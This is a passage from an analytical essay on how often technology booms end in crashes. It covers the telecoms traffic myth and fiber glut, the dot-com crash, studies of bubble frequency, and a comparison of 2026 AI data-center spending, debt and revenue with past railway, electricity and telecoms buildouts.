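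The veterans still said nothing in public. Several felt it would be disloyal to criticise a member of their small profession in front of outsiders. The claim was also useful, because engineers who wanted bigger budgets didn't have to justify them closely if the internet was growing that fast.

Executives at the carrier Genuity decided that telling the truth about its traffic would hurt the company. If investors believed that total traffic was growing tenfold a year and Genuity reported that its own had doubled, they would conclude that it had lost 80% of its market share, when it had lost none. Genuity could stay silent without harm because investors didn't expect carriers to publish traffic figures, whereas the buyers in Milgrom's model treat silence as bad news.

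AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, although two of the company's researchers had published evidence against it. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko met the division's managers and persuaded them that the true figure was about twofold. AT&T's own internet traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling, but many of the people at the meeting seemed disappointed. Odlyzko thinks they had believed in the tenfold growth, and that claiming to be losing market share had helped them get money from head office.

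Doubters also had a poor record. Around 1990 carriers expected demand to keep growing at about 10% a year, as telephone calls had, and the surge of 1995 and 1996 surprised them. Later events could also seem to confirm the myth. When Britain's academic network doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998, it announced in a press release that afternoon use had quickly passed 80 of the 90 megabits per second available. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the network's daily statistics and found that traffic had risen by less than a third.

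The argument over internet traffic growth continued after the crash. In 2001 Larry Roberts, one of the internet's early architects, claimed that traffic was growing fourfold a year and would keep doing so until 2008. According to Caslon Analytics, Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocol, doubted that it had ever grown by even 300% a year. He was probably wrong about 1995 and 1996. Roberts had a company that made network equipment, while Cerf was contradicting the story told by his own employer, WorldCom.

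### The fiber glut

Companies spent $35 billion laying 100 million miles of optical fiber around the world in about two years, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* (2001). A mile of cable containing 100 fibers counts as 100 miles. At the end of 1998, American phone companies had about 23 million miles in total.

The traffic figure was only one of the causes. In Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*, the head of a North Carolina trade association recalls officials saying that traffic doubled every 90 days, at a time when capital was easy to get. The economist Shane Greenstein blames carriers for making huge investments without coordination, each expecting high demand. The railway traffic takers made the same error when they each counted the same passengers. Other people Gerena cites blame a 1996 law that encouraged new companies to enter the market.

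Coffman and Odlyzko found that internet traffic growth had been remarkably steady since 1997 and did not collapse in 2000. They concluded that the industry was suffering because investors had realised that the growth rates they had assumed were fantasies.

Reports of how much fiber was in use ranged from 1% to 35% because they measured different things. Suppose a cable contains 100 fibers and its owner has attached lasers to 35 of them, which engineers call lighting them. If average traffic fills a tenth of the lit fibers' capacity, one analyst can correctly report that 35% of the fiber is lit, and another that 10% of the lit capacity is in use. If better equipment would let each fiber carry ten times as much data, traffic is using only 0.35% of the cable's potential capacity.

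The bank Merrill Lynch estimated in 2001 that carriers had lit 35% of their fiber and were using 3% of their active capacity on average. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy 2002) explains that newspapers often quoted the 3% as if the other 97% were idle. Networks need spare capacity for their busiest moments, and average use had historically been only about 15%. Merrill's estimate of average use for 2002, on a broader definition, was 10.7%.

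Fiber makers used that number to argue that there was no glut. A team at the manufacturer OFS Fitel assumed that peak traffic was ten times the average, which put the peak at 107% of capacity and implied a shortage by the following winter. Merrill's analysts thought the ratio was five or six, which puts the peak at 54% to 64%. The president of the industry's trade association warned that some people would pick up the phone and get no dial tone. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* claimed that only three American routes had a glut. A consultancy wrote it with its client Williams Communications, which later filed for bankruptcy.

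Prices were better evidence because buyers and sellers were risking their own money. Gerena reports that a fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, a fall of 89% in two years.

Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, correctly assumed that traffic would double each year, but it still went bankrupt. Its plan relied on rivals struggling to get the special fiber, ships and permits. The rivals got them, and many believed the higher growth figure.

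WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on July 21, 2002, then the biggest corporate failure in history, according to the Associated Press. Its managers had fraudulently recorded billions of dollars of everyday costs, mainly fees for using other companies' lines, as investments, which made the company look profitable. These accounts had been audited and filed under securities laws meant to deter false statements.

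By October 2002 the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and a reported $2 trillion of market value, FCC chairman Michael Powell (2002) told a Goldman Sachs conference. Some insiders had sold their shares in time. Herald-Standard's *Telecom company executives say service won't be disrupted* quotes a senator as saying that Global Crossing's founder sold $734 million of shares before the collapse.

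Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, estimates that about $100 billion of the money spent on long-haul fiber was wasted. He judges the dot-coms, the companies that sold goods and services over the web, much less harshly. They used up only $10 billion to $20 billion of real investment, and he thinks Yahoo alone more than made up for all the failures.

### The dot-com crash

Dot-com shareholders fared much worse than society did. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, stood at 1,005 in August 1995, when the browser company Netscape went public. It peaked at 5,132 on March 10, 2000, then fell 77% to a low of 1,185 in September 2002, wiping out $4.4 trillion, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*. The index didn't set a new closing record until April 2015, and after inflation it didn't recover until January 2018.

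In February 2000 investors valued the online toy shop eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, although its 1999 revenue was $30 million, about what Toys "R" Us took in a day. The plan was to grow fast, whatever the losses, and become profitable later. A figure implying that internet traffic grew twelvefold a year made this plan look more sensible than it was, because at that rate a company that waited a year would have missed most of the market. eToys closed in March 2001, when its shares were worth nine cents.

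### Analysts and the 2003 settlement

Many investors relied on analysts whose banks earned fees from the companies the analysts covered, an arrangement that had already produced poor advice in the early 1990s. Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, was the most influential telecoms analyst. He recommended WorldCom for years while advising its managers.

In November 1999 Grubman raised his rating of AT&T, after Citigroup's chief executive, Sanford Weill, asked him to take a fresh look at the company. AT&T then gave the bank a leading role in a huge share sale, and Weill helped Grubman's children get into a sought-after nursery school. Weill said he had never told an analyst what to write. At Merrill Lynch, the internet analyst Henry Blodget privately disparaged shares his firm was recommending to the public.

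In April 2003 ten banks settled with the SEC, New York's attorney general and other regulators for about $1.4 billion. Of this, $875 million was for penalties and repayments, $432.5 million was for independent research and $80 million was for investor education. Grubman paid $15 million and Blodget $4 million, and both accepted lifetime bans from the securities industry. None of them admitted or denied the charges. The banks had to separate research from banking, stop paying analysts out of banking revenue and keep them out of meetings to win clients.

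Regulators alleged that some of Grubman's reports on carriers, including Level 3 and Williams, were misleading because they left out his doubts. A witness before the House Financial Services Committee in 2002 blamed the telecoms collapse on "rational manipulation" of the capital markets. Manipulation can't be the whole explanation, because engineers at AT&T who earned no banking fees also believed in tenfold growth. Odlyzko argues that corruption was only part of the cause.

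### Which predictions came true

People who heard this hype in the late 1990s also heard some good forecasts. The table includes predictions from enthusiasts and the two researchers who corrected them.

| Prediction | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people online by 2005 | Experts cited by the Commerce Department, 1998 | Came true on time |
| $300 billion of annual trade between businesses over the internet by 2002 | Commerce Department, 1998 | US businesses traded far more than that electronically, but mostly over older private networks |
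| Hundreds of satellites providing fast connections everywhere by 2002 | Commerce Department, 1998 | Starlink began offering this in 2020, 18 years late |
| Home connections of 2.88 megabits per second by 2000 | Jack Rickard, a trade journal editor, 1996 | Most homes still used slow modems in 2000; typical speeds got there late in the decade |
| Data overtaking voice on US long-distance networks around 2002 | Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998 | About right: at the end of 2000 the internet carried roughly half as much as voice and was doubling yearly |
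| Traffic doubling each year until 2010 | Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001 | Too high: growth slowed to about 50–60% a year |
| Online shops making traditional toy stores obsolete "soon" | Toby Lenk, head of eToys, 2000 | Toys "R" Us closed its US stores in 2018, partly because of its debts |

The forecast of a billion users required only that more people do what 100 million were already doing. Rickard's forecast and the satellite forecast depended on somebody paying to build expensive connections to customers. Lenk was partly right about shopping, but investors who bought eToys at $86 still lost money.

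### AI growth figures

Outsiders can now measure internet traffic well. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) adds up the data passing through exchange points and finds growth of 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024. Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of web traffic, separately reported 25.0% and 17.2% for the same years. If two separate estimates like these had been available in 1998, the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days would probably not have lasted the year.

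Some AI growth figures are just as open to outside checks. Anyone can run a released model on a set of test problems, compare its price with last year's, or survey workers about how much they use it. If a company exaggerated any of these figures, rivals and researchers would point it out.

Other figures come only from the companies. In May 2025 Google announced that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier, which is a doubling every 65 days. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. By October 2025 the figure was 1.3 quadrillion, and the pace had slowed to a doubling roughly every 100 days. No outsider can count Google's tokens, and the unit has some of the same problems as UUNET's capacity times distance. A model that writes pages of hidden reasoning before each answer uses far more tokens without serving any more people.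 Google didn't say that the growth would last. If the May rate had continued for five years, the company would have been processing several million tokens a second for every person alive.

Claims about progress inside AI laboratories, such as Amodei's statement that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026, most resemble UUNET's. The people who hold the data profit when others believe growth is fast, and outsiders see the data only if a company lets them. Rivals have little reason to object, because reporting slower progress might make them appear to be falling behind, as Genuity feared. But AI companies release new models every few months, whereas UUNET's customers never saw the network's total traffic. If progress inside the laboratories is much slower than Amodei says, that should start to be visible in the public models within a year or so.

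## How often technology booms end in a crash

Railways, electricity and the internet all changed the economy, which is why people still talk about them. Anyone who compares AI only with these three has already assumed that AI will matter too. Company heads seldom compare their products to technologies that faded, such as the airship. Altman and Pachocki, for example, compared AI to power lines reaching a rural town.

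In 1929 the developers of the Empire State Building announced that airships would dock at its mast, but passenger airship travel ended after the Hindenburg fire of 1937. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". American utilities later cancelled about half the reactors they had ordered. Airlines took out options on more than 70 Concorde supersonic airliners, but only 14 entered service. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on an earlier form of AI called expert systems, which applied rules people had written by hand. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987.

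Some of these technologies were still useful. Nuclear plants, for example, supply nearly a fifth of American electricity. But they all fell far short of the promises, and people rarely mention them when predicting what AI will do.

Memory is also biased in the other direction, because a crash makes a boom famous, while few people write books about an industry whose shares doubled and then stayed up. The well-known cases therefore probably exaggerate both how often a promoted technology transforms the economy and how often a boom ends in a crash.

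Goldfarb and Kirsch use racehorses to illustrate the problem with studying only booms that crashed. Suppose every Triple Crown winner ate more oats than vegetables. This wouldn't show that oats help horses win, since the horses that came last may have eaten the same. To learn what makes booms crash, a researcher also needs to study booms that didn't crash and technologies that never had a boom.

### Fifty-eight innovations

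Goldfarb and Kirsch, who are business school professors, studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They took them from economists' research on long waves, which are swings in growth that last for decades. For each one they read newspapers and histories to find out how people at the time expected to make money from it. They concluded that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

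- Nobody knows which companies will profit from the innovation, or how.
- Investors can buy "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it.
- A persuasive story leads investors and founders to expect the same future. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic did this for aviation.
- Many of the buyers are novices.

The internet boom met all four conditions. As evidence of the last, venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 40% of venture capital investments in 2000, up from 10% in the early 1990s.

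The study is partly circular, however. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if many novices invested and they can identify a story that went with it, so two of their four conditions are partly true by definition. A crash that hurt only professionals wouldn't count. Their list also comes from research on innovations that economists already considered important, so it leaves out most of the flops. That makes it useful for studying which important technologies set off manias, but poorly suited to estimating how often a promoted technology turns out to be important.

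AI clearly meets the third condition. It has met the second more fully since November 2026, when the public could first buy shares in Anthropic. It meets the first less fully than it did, if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic already makes a profit. Determining whether it meets the fourth would require brokers' records.

### Industries whose shares doubled

The economist Eugene Fama has long doubted that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, tested this on American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. The paper selected industries by returns alone, regardless of any technology or story behind the rise. It found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years.

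The chance of a crash rose with the size of the run-up. It was about 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50%, 53% at 100%, and 80% at 150%. Yet Fama was right about average returns, which were not unusually low after a run-up. For example, if someone puts $1,000 into each of ten such industries, and five fall by 40% while five rise by 60%, the $10,000 becomes $11,000 even though half of the industries crashed. Even the industries that crashed often rose for months first.

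The sample is small, and several of the 40 cases come from the late-1990s boom. But the rule for including a case uses only prices known at the time, so hindsight can't influence which cases count. The study and Goldfarb and Kirsch's book both came out three years before ChatGPT, so nobody chose the thresholds with AI in mind.

### Three in four buildouts

William Gildea assembled a much larger sample for *AI Investment Brief*, a publication for professionals who follow the AI economy. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) summarises the results. Gildea looked at nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout, such as track, factories or power stations. Three in four of these ended in a bust, including the booms in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s.

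Among the booms that went bust, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. If 150 of the 200 booms went bust, about 75 of them, or 38% of all the booms, had a fall of 58% or more. Most booms therefore didn't end with a fall that large, though someone who remembers only "three in four" and "58%" may think they did.

A fall from the peak also overstates what many holders lost. Shares that rise from $100 to $300 and then drop 58% are worth $126, so the earliest buyers are still ahead. People who bought near the top lose the most, and there are usually a lot of them.

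The 200 booms are not independent evidence, because one crash can end several at once, as the crash of 1929 did for radio, aircraft and utility shares. The count of busts also depends on how Gildea distinguished a bust from an ordinary downturn, which must be difficult for industries that left few price records.

Warren and Gildea think AI resembles past busts because investors can buy companies that do only AI, and because outside money, much of it borrowed, is paying for the construction. But revenue has so far kept up with the cost of the data centers in use, which they see as an important difference. Their publisher's customers pay to be told what to watch, so a mixed verdict suits its business. That is no reason to doubt the count, but it would help to see how Gildea classified the doubtful cases.

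### Deutsche Bank's five signals

On December 1, 2026, newspapers in several countries reported a study of 19 technologies over 200 years, from railways to semiconductors, by the research institute of Deutsche Bank. Its analysts looked for signals that had come before large falls in the shares of the leading companies. 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近* (2026), on a Chinese financial site, lists five and gives their current state:

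| Signal | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading shares double in two years | Yes |
| They beat the rest of the market by at least 50% over those two years | Yes |
| Share prices, relative to average earnings over a full business cycle, are more than 1.5 times their 20-year average | Yes |
| An index of the leaders weighted by company size beats an equally weighted one by 25% in two years | No |
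| The number of shares that qualify as leaders doubles in three years | No |

In past cycles with three signals, the median fall from peak to trough was 67% after inflation. Shares that fall that far have to triple to recover.

The figure rests on few cases, since there are only 19 technologies and not all of them reached three signals. The first two signals also mostly measure the same thing, because shares that double in two years have usually beaten the market by a wide margin too. And if the analysts chose the thresholds after looking at these 19 histories, the signals will predict future crashes less accurately than they match past ones.

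The analysts Werther (2026) quotes in *Achtung* say that history doesn't necessarily point to an imminent crash. Past shakeouts usually needed an outside trigger, such as a recession or a funding shortage, and the analysts expect neither soon. They also see few of the bankruptcies and forced mergers that marked earlier shakeouts.

They also looked separately at seven information technologies, whose shares beat the market by 10 to 28% a year for the first five years. Radiocor's *Deutsche Bank*, an Italian wire report, adds that the lead peaked after about 5.4 years and that about half of it was typically gone by the tenth year. The analysts date AI from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which would put the peak in the spring of 2028. But a case could also be made for 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The peak would then have come in early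 2018, before most of the gains.

Deutsche Bank earns money by trading shares, arranging share sales and advising investors. At the time, according to EconoTimes' *Deutsche Bank Sees S&P 500 at 9,000 by 2027 Amid AI Investment* (2026), the bank expected profits at large American companies to grow by 19% in 2027, while its credit team advised clients to hold less debt than usual from chipmakers and data-center projects. A bank that wanted only to sell AI shares would be unlikely to publish a median fall of 67%, so the warning has some credibility. But it gives no date, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

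The results are much better in a sample from the asset manager Ninety One (2026), which looked at technologies that replaced an older one. Shares in the new technology had high returns in the first phase of adoption and somewhat outperformed the market even in the later phase. But the sample includes only technologies that succeeded, and someone buying shares in the 1890s didn't know which ones those would be.

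### The estimate depends on the comparison

A forecaster can get very different estimates from Gildea's counts alone of the chance that AI shares will fall by 58% or more within three years of their peak. The first two rows of the table use his figures, rounded, and the third is invented.

| Comparison set | Cases | Busts | Falls of 58% or more | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the technologies he studied | 800 | 150 | 75 | 9% |
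| Booms with a physical buildout | 200 | 150 | 75 | 38% |
| Buildout booms in which revenue kept up with costs (invented) | 40 | 20 | 10 | 25% |

The figure in the first row is too low for AI, because most of the 800 never had a buildout boom and AI is having one. It also leaves out any crashes among the other 600. The second row is a better starting point. The third would be better still, because revenue is the main thing that seems to set AI apart from past busts, but no one has counted it.

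A forecaster could narrow the set of past booms to those most like AI, but few cases would remain. If she found ten and five had crashed, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Someone with a stake in the answer could also stop narrowing at whichever set gives the estimate they want. The forecaster should therefore choose the traits that define the set before looking at the outcomes, and also publish the estimates from wider sets.

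A trait that AI shares with past busts is evidence of a coming bust only if it was less common among the booms that survived. Suppose 150 of 200 booms went bust, and 140 of those busts had pure-play companies. If 45 of the 50 surviving booms also had them, then 140 of the 185 booms with pure plays went bust. That is 76%, barely above the 75% rate for all 200 booms. If only 25 of the survivors had them, the figure is 140 out of 165, or 85%. Readers therefore can't conclude much from Warren and Gildea's remark that AI shares two traits with past busts until they know how common those traits were among the survivors.

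By Deutsche Bank's figures, the leading AI shares have doubled in two years and beaten the rest of the market by at least 50%. Based on Greenwood, Shleifer and You's sample, the chance of a 40% fall in the next two years is therefore 20% or more, and above half only if the lead is close to 100%. This estimate is probably a little high for AI, because the three economists used standard industry groups, while analysts who pick "the leading AI shares" tend to pick companies that have already risen.

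A forecaster without inside knowledge could reasonably estimate a 30% to 50% chance that AI shares will fall by 40% or more by the end of 2028. Anyone who says 5% or 95% should explain why AI differs so much from the earlier cases.

### What the crash rate leaves open

These figures all concern whether investors will lose money, and they are much less informative about whether or when AI will transform the economy. Deutsche Bank's analysts think the share trade may be at a late stage while the technology is at an early one, a view that Teleborsa's *Dalle ferrovie all'AI* (2026) put in its headline. The analysts see no historical reason why a mature share trade should stop AI from raising productivity. Deutsche Bank's Jim Reid separately told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains were probably years away.

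Deutsche Bank analysts Adrian Cox and Stefan Abrudan had drawn a similar distinction a year earlier. They asked whether there might be more than one AI bubble, and considered share prices, investment and the technology separately (Langer 2025, *Deutsche Bank*).

Morck (2021) argues in *Kindleberger Cycles*, much as Harford does, that manias can benefit society. He puts the typical return on corporate research at 10 to 15% a year for the company that pays for it and well over 40% for society, and suggests that manias fund worthwhile research that companies would otherwise skip.

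As evidence, he points out that stock markets prone to manias financed the early industrialisation of every large rich country. But this sample includes only countries that became rich. To show that manias helped, he would also need to look at countries that had manias and stayed poor.

Among these samples, only Gildea's list is broad enough to suggest how often a new technology transforms the economy. If "transform" means a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, hardly any of the 800 would qualify, so the starting estimate for a technology she knows nothing else about is below 1%. She knows much more about AI and should revise this estimate substantially, based on what AI systems can do and how fast businesses adopt them. The price of AI shares is a poor reason to revise it in either direction.

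A crash could still delay transformative AI. The American utility crash and the telecoms crash did little to hold back the use of electricity or the internet, but the British electrical crash after 1882 may have delayed electrification in Britain by years. AI developers that depend on outside money to train their next models could be delayed in the same way. If that money ran out in 2027, a forecaster who expected transformative AI in 2030 would have good reason to choose a later year.

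## How AI spending compares with the earlier booms

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers and the chips inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up these forecasts from the companies' October earnings reports. In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks their total is likely to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

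In early January 2026, Ren and Reinicke reported that analysts expected the same four companies to spend about $440 billion in total over the next year. Within weeks, the companies' own plans totaled more than $640 billion.

A company can have ordinary business reasons to build, and it may be building with someone else's money, so sums this large don't prove that company heads expect AI to transform the economy.

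### Five booms on one scale

The usual way to compare booms is to divide a year's investment by gross domestic product (GDP), the country's output in that year.

| Boom | Yearly investment as a share of GDP | Where the money came from | Revenue against cost | How long the assets last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | About 7% | Private individuals, mostly buying shares | £12.7 million of revenue in 1850 on £246 million invested | Tunnels and embankments: a century or more |
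| US railroads, early 1870s | Nearly 5% at the peak | Bonds for more than three-quarters, many sold in Europe | Barely 100 of 350 companies were paying dividends in late 1872 | As in Britain |
| US electricity, late 1920s | Roughly 1% | Bonds and shares, many sold by holding companies | Power companies mostly covered their costs, but many holding companies couldn't pay their debts after 1929 | Power stations and lines: 30 to 50 years |
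| US telecoms, 2000 | A little over 1% | Bonds, loans and shares | The price of a fast cross-country link fell 89% in two years | Fiber: 25 years or more |
| AI, 2026 | 2 to 2.5% | Mostly the big companies' own cash, with fast-growing debt | By one estimate, revenue is 143% of the yearly cost of data centers in service | Servers: about six years; buildings: up to 40 |

The estimates of electricity and telecoms spending as a share of GDP are the roughest. American power companies spent somewhat under $1 billion a year on new plant and equipment in the late 1920s, when GDP was about $100 billion. Phone and data carriers spent a little over $100 billion in 2000, when GDP was about $10 trillion.

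Other writers give very different shares for the same booms because they count different things. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, describes the fiber boom as a rise in IT investment from 3% of GDP to nearly 5%. That figure includes computers and software bought by businesses of every kind, such as an insurer's new desktop PCs. For American railroads he gives a peak of nearly 5% and an average of about 2.5% through the 1870s and 1880s. AI spending looks about equal to the railroad average and half the railroad peak.

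Estimates for AI vary less. Alhambra Partners' *Weekly Market Pulse*, an investment adviser's newsletter, puts AI spending at 2 to 2.5% of US GDP. Ahamed says 2 to 3%, because he adds Oracle and start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic to the four biggest spenders. According to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026), Torsten Slok of the asset manager Apollo thinks the AI data center buildout is less than half the size of the American housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP. That would put the buildout under 3.3%.

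The four companies' $730 billion in spending is 2.3% of US GDP, which is about $32 trillion, but not all of it goes to AI. Only $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter went to its cloud business, AWS. Leaving out a third of Amazon's yearly total lowers the share to about 2%. Leaving out what the four companies build abroad would lower it further, while adding other buyers would raise it.

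The US Federal Reserve made the same comparison in its November report on financial stability. According to a Chinese newspaper's summary, *美联储重磅报告* (Fan, 2026), the Fed thinks the pace of AI investment may soon pass that of the 1990s telecoms cycle. On the figures in the table, AI passed it some time ago, so the Fed must be counting telecoms more broadly or AI more narrowly.

The size of a boom is a poor guide to how investors fare. The electricity boom was the smallest of the five, yet utility shares lost almost 90% of their value.

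### Chips don't wait for customers

Fiber laid in 2000 could stay in the ground until traffic caught up, and demand for Britain's railways had time to catch up with the network by 1860. Most AI spending goes on equipment that won't last that long. Google told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

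If the data centers last 20 years on average, every $100 billion spent in those proportions loses about $12.6 billion of value a year ($65 billion ÷ 6, plus $35 billion ÷ 20). A $100 billion railway that lasted 50 years would lose $2 billion a year. If all four companies bought the same mix as Google, their 2026 spending alone would add about $92 billion a year to their combined costs, not counting electricity or staff.

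This weakens the argument that a mania at least leaves the public with something useful. After an AI crash, the buildings and power connections would remain, but about two-thirds of the money would have gone to equipment that lasts six years. But a glut of chips would clear much faster than the glut of fiber did, because companies could stop replacing them.

### The crash of 1873

The American railroad network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Ahamed, who has written a book about the aftermath, reports that railroads raised more than three-quarters of the money for this expansion by selling bonds.

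Bonds made the railroads vulnerable to small drops in earnings. A line that cost $10 million, with three-quarters of it borrowed at 7%, would owe $525,000 a year in interest. It could pay that if it earned $600,000, but would default if earnings fell to $500,000. The same line funded entirely with shares would cut its dividend from 6% to 5% and keep operating, which is roughly how British shareholders took their losses after 1847.

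Companies had built duplicate lines, and many lines ran through thinly populated parts of the Midwest where there was little to carry. The most ambitious project was the Northern Pacific, from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. Its sponsor, Jay Cooke, was the country's best-known banker and had sold $2 billion of government bonds to the public during the Civil War. He promised to raise $100 million for the railroad.

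War between France and Prussia then disrupted the European markets where American railroads had been borrowing. By the start of 1873 Cooke had raised only $14 million, and less than a third of the track had been laid. He began lending the railroad his own bank's deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time. On September 18 the big New York banks refused to lend him any more, and his bank closed.

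The New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. Within two years, a third of all American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest and construction had almost ceased. Ahamed thinks the crash set the network back by about five years. Railroads went on to support American growth for half a century, but a prediction made in 1872 of when a given town would get its line would probably have been wrong.

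Ahamed finds the parallel with AI frightening, mainly because AI companies used to pay for construction out of profits and have now started to borrow. He has a book about 1873 to sell, which gives him a reason to stress the parallel, but his railroad figures don't depend on his motives.

### Where the AI money comes from

The borrowing is recent. Fitzgerald puts the four big companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, at $62 billion over the last twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. For Amazon, Google and Meta, it was negative in the third quarter. The bond manager PIMCO expects capital spending to take about 94% of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Even Microsoft, which had the most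 cash to spare, returned to the bond market in October, according to Atkins's *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (2026).

Published totals for AI debt this year run from under $300 billion to over $680 billion, and most of them can be right at once:

- EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives $228 billion to $296 billion for bonds from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.
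- S&P Global has $326 billion of borrowing by the same five, which Global Rift says is triple last year's total.
- The Fed has over $680 billion by October, against $130 billion in all of 2023. It counts every borrower whose debt pays for advanced computing, including data-center developers. It leaves out some private deals, so the true total is higher.

The big companies have also made commitments that don't appear in their accounts as debt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports the Fed's count for seven companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. They have signed over $1 trillion of leases that haven't started yet, and have another $2 trillion or more in guarantees and in take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. Their ordinary debt is about $800 billion.

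Adding these figures together exaggerates the burden, as the Fed warns. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today at 5% interest, and a guarantee requires no payment unless it is called on.

Some of the guarantees help suppliers' customers buy from them. Fan reports that chipmakers often promise lenders a minimum resale value for the chips that secure a loan. If a small data-center company borrows $100 million to buy chips, for example, the chipmaker might promise the lender that they will sell for at least $40 million in three years. If demand slumps and they sell for only $10 million, the chipmaker owes the lender $30 million in the same year that its own sales collapse. In the telecoms boom, equipment makers such as Lucent lent carriers money to buy equipment from them and lost heavily when the carriers failed.

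Suppliers also buy shares in their customers. Google and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to buy Anthropic stock alongside its public sale, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $111 billion on computing from Google and $31 billion from Microsoft. Ren and Reinicke describe similar arrangements between OpenAI and several large technology companies. The chips and computing are real, but orders from a customer the supplier funds are weaker evidence that the customer's own customers want the product.

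### Does revenue cover the cost?

Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers in service today. Revenue has to grow 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centers companies have committed to for the next two years.

If revenue is now $143 for every $100 of yearly cost, growth of 64% a year would raise it to about $385 in two years. The estimate therefore implies that the yearly cost of running AI data centers will nearly quadruple in that time. If revenue grew by only 40% a year, it would cover about 73% of the higher cost. The estimate assumes that companies carry out their plans, but Warren and Gildea point out that they can still cancel chip orders that haven't arrived.

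The 143% also depends on how long chips last, and nobody yet knows how much a customer in 2031 will pay to use a chip made in 2026. With Google's mix of spending, cutting server life from six years to four raises yearly depreciation by 43%. That would wipe out the surplus if the estimate assumes six years and counts no other costs. The real effect would be smaller because power and staff cost the same either way.

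Adding up AI companies' revenues can overstate what customers spend. When a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 for computing, the two companies report $160 in revenue, but the customer spent only $100. If an AI developer pays its cloud bill with investors' money, the cloud company reports revenue that didn't come from the developer's customers. This happens at OpenAI, which took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and used up another $3.7 billion of cash, spending about $1.65 for every dollar it earned.

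A harsher test compares what customers pay the two leading AI developers with the cost of the new equipment. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was almost $17 billion. Adding OpenAI's first-quarter revenue and multiplying the total by four gives about $91 billion a year. That would roughly cover the $92 billion in value that the four big companies' 2026 purchases will lose each year, leaving nothing for electricity, staff, earlier purchases or profit.

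The test is too harsh, because it leaves out what customers pay Google, Microsoft and smaller developers for those companies' own AI products, and because OpenAI has probably grown since March. Still, under both estimates, revenue has to keep growing very fast.

### What spending shows about belief

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* interprets the data centers as a national bet on reaching artificial general intelligence. If that were right, spending this much money would be evidence that those paying for them expect something close to transformative AI.

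The companies explain the spending differently. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that AI was a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and that AWS could grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. He thought AWS could reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue in five to ten years. The forecast is huge, but Amazon as a whole already sells over $700 billion a year. Fitzgerald, who counts how often each company's executives mention superintelligence on calls with investors, found no mentions by Amazon's or Google's. That is only weak evidence about what the executives believe, since investors mostly ask about next year's revenue.

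Investors don't need to believe in transformative AI to justify the size of the buildout. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites industry estimates of more than $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years. With the same mix of assets as Google's, $5 trillion of assets would lose about $630 billion of value a year. A 10% return for investors would add $500 billion to the revenue needed. With electricity and staff on top, AI companies would need well over $1 trillion of revenue a year, or around 1% of world output. That would make AI one of the world's largest industries, but that is still far short of another industrial revolution.

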